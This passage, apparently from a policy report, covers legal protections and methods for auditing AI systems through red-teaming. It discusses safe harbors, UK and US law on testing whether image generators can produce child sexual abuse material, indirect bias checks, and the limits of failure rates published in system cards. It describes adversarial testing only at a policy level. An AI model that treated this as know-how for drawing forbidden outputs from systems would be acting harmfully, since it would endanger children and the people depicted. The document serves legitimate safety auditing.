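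Some companies have offered partial protection. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, an article on the same proposal, notes that OpenAI extended its safe harbor to "academic model safety research" after an early draft. In January 2026, the security company HackerOne (2026) announced a standard safe harbor for good-faith AI testing for other organizations to adopt. CyberScoop reports that it also covers research on AI safety and unintended outputs, which could include refusal gaps. The safe harbor helps an auditor only if the audited company has adopted it.

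### Images that are illegal to create

An auditor can test sexualized edits of adults on photographs of consenting volunteers, because the English offense of creating a fake intimate image applies only if the person shown did not consent. Auditors cannot use this method to test edits of children.

Since June 29, 2026, the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has allowed the government to create a legal defense for testers it authorizes. The power covers tests of whether a system can produce child sexual abuse material, extreme pornography or, in England and Wales, fake intimate images of adults. The government may set conditions, charge fees and withdraw an authorization. But the defense requires further regulations, which the government did not appear to have made by early December 2026.

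Home Office minister Hanson (2025) wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the change was needed because the existing law left developers unable to find out when safeguards fail or whether a fix works.

Few outsiders will benefit directly. According to *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, by the UK's AI Security Institute, the government plans to authorize a small number of organizations as testers, such as AI developers and charities. The institute is helping to design the conditions. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, names the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that combats child abuse imagery, as a possible tester. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse*, the foundation welcomes the power but argues that testing should be mandatory before release. The Act's testing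 provisions don't require testers to compare results by the child's sex or ethnicity, so a system could pass a test while protecting some children less than others.

*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) reports that no US federal law protected such testing as of September 2025. Arkansas exempts adversarial testing from its own law, but testers there are still subject to federal law.

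Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, told Mithani that Congress should pass a narrow safe harbor. The Justice Department could instead publish a letter protecting testers, or the president could issue an executive order, but a later administration could rescind either. A safe harbor might attract offenders who pose as testers, so Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors, which would exclude independent auditors unless the company hired them. OpenAI's *Child Protection Blueprint* asks states for a safe harbor covering good-faith efforts to prevent such material.

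Until the law changes, most testers have to rely on lawful substitutes, such as related content and scenarios. The industry guide *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (Technology Coalition, 2026) acknowledges that this limits what they can learn. A common assumption is that a model able to depict both children and nude adults can combine them. Removing one of those concepts from the training data may not make a model safe. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary experiments in which her team filtered out about 94 percent of the training data for a concept such as children. The model could still produce a picture of a child wearing glasses.

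Auditors can detect unequal protection indirectly, without requesting sexualized edits of children. Castleman and Korolova, for example, had people rate how old girls looked in generated pictures. A developer could also show auditors the ages its safety filter assigns to ordinary photographs of children, taken and used with their parents' permission. If the filter mistook Black girls for adults more often than White girls, it would probably protect Black girls less well against sexualized edits.

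### What developers disclose

The safety reports that developers publish with new models, often called system cards, give outsiders limited help with these questions. The OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic results described earlier don't compare target groups.

Failure rates can differ widely between groups even when the overall rate is low. Anthropic's failure rate of 0.47 percent for Claude Fable 5.1 on claude.ai combines seven languages. If each language had the same number of requests and all the failures were in one language, that language's failure rate would be about 3.3 percent. In OpenAI's sexual content tests, 0.52 percent of attempts produced a forbidden picture. If a tenth of the attempts concerned men and every forbidden picture showed a man, the failure rate for men would be 5.2 percent.

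Comparing one system card with the next is also risky. The Technology Coalition warns that a change in failure counts means little unless the tests are comparable, because a company may find more failures by testing more rigorously. A developer that replaces easy requests with harder ones could report more failures even if its patch worked.

An outsider can partly check a claim that compares two publicly available products. For example, a tester could send the same harmful requests to Claude on claude.ai and through Anthropic's API without a system prompt, to see whether claude.ai fails less often. But at a failure rate of 0.47 percent, 1,000 requests would produce only about five failures on claude.ai, and sending that many could get the tester's account suspended. Comparing target groups would take many more requests.

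Checking a claim about a patch also requires the old version, or records that outsiders can trust. A developer could give an independent auditor access to both versions and publish the number of requests, harmful responses and over-refusals for each group before and after the change, without revealing any harmful prompts.
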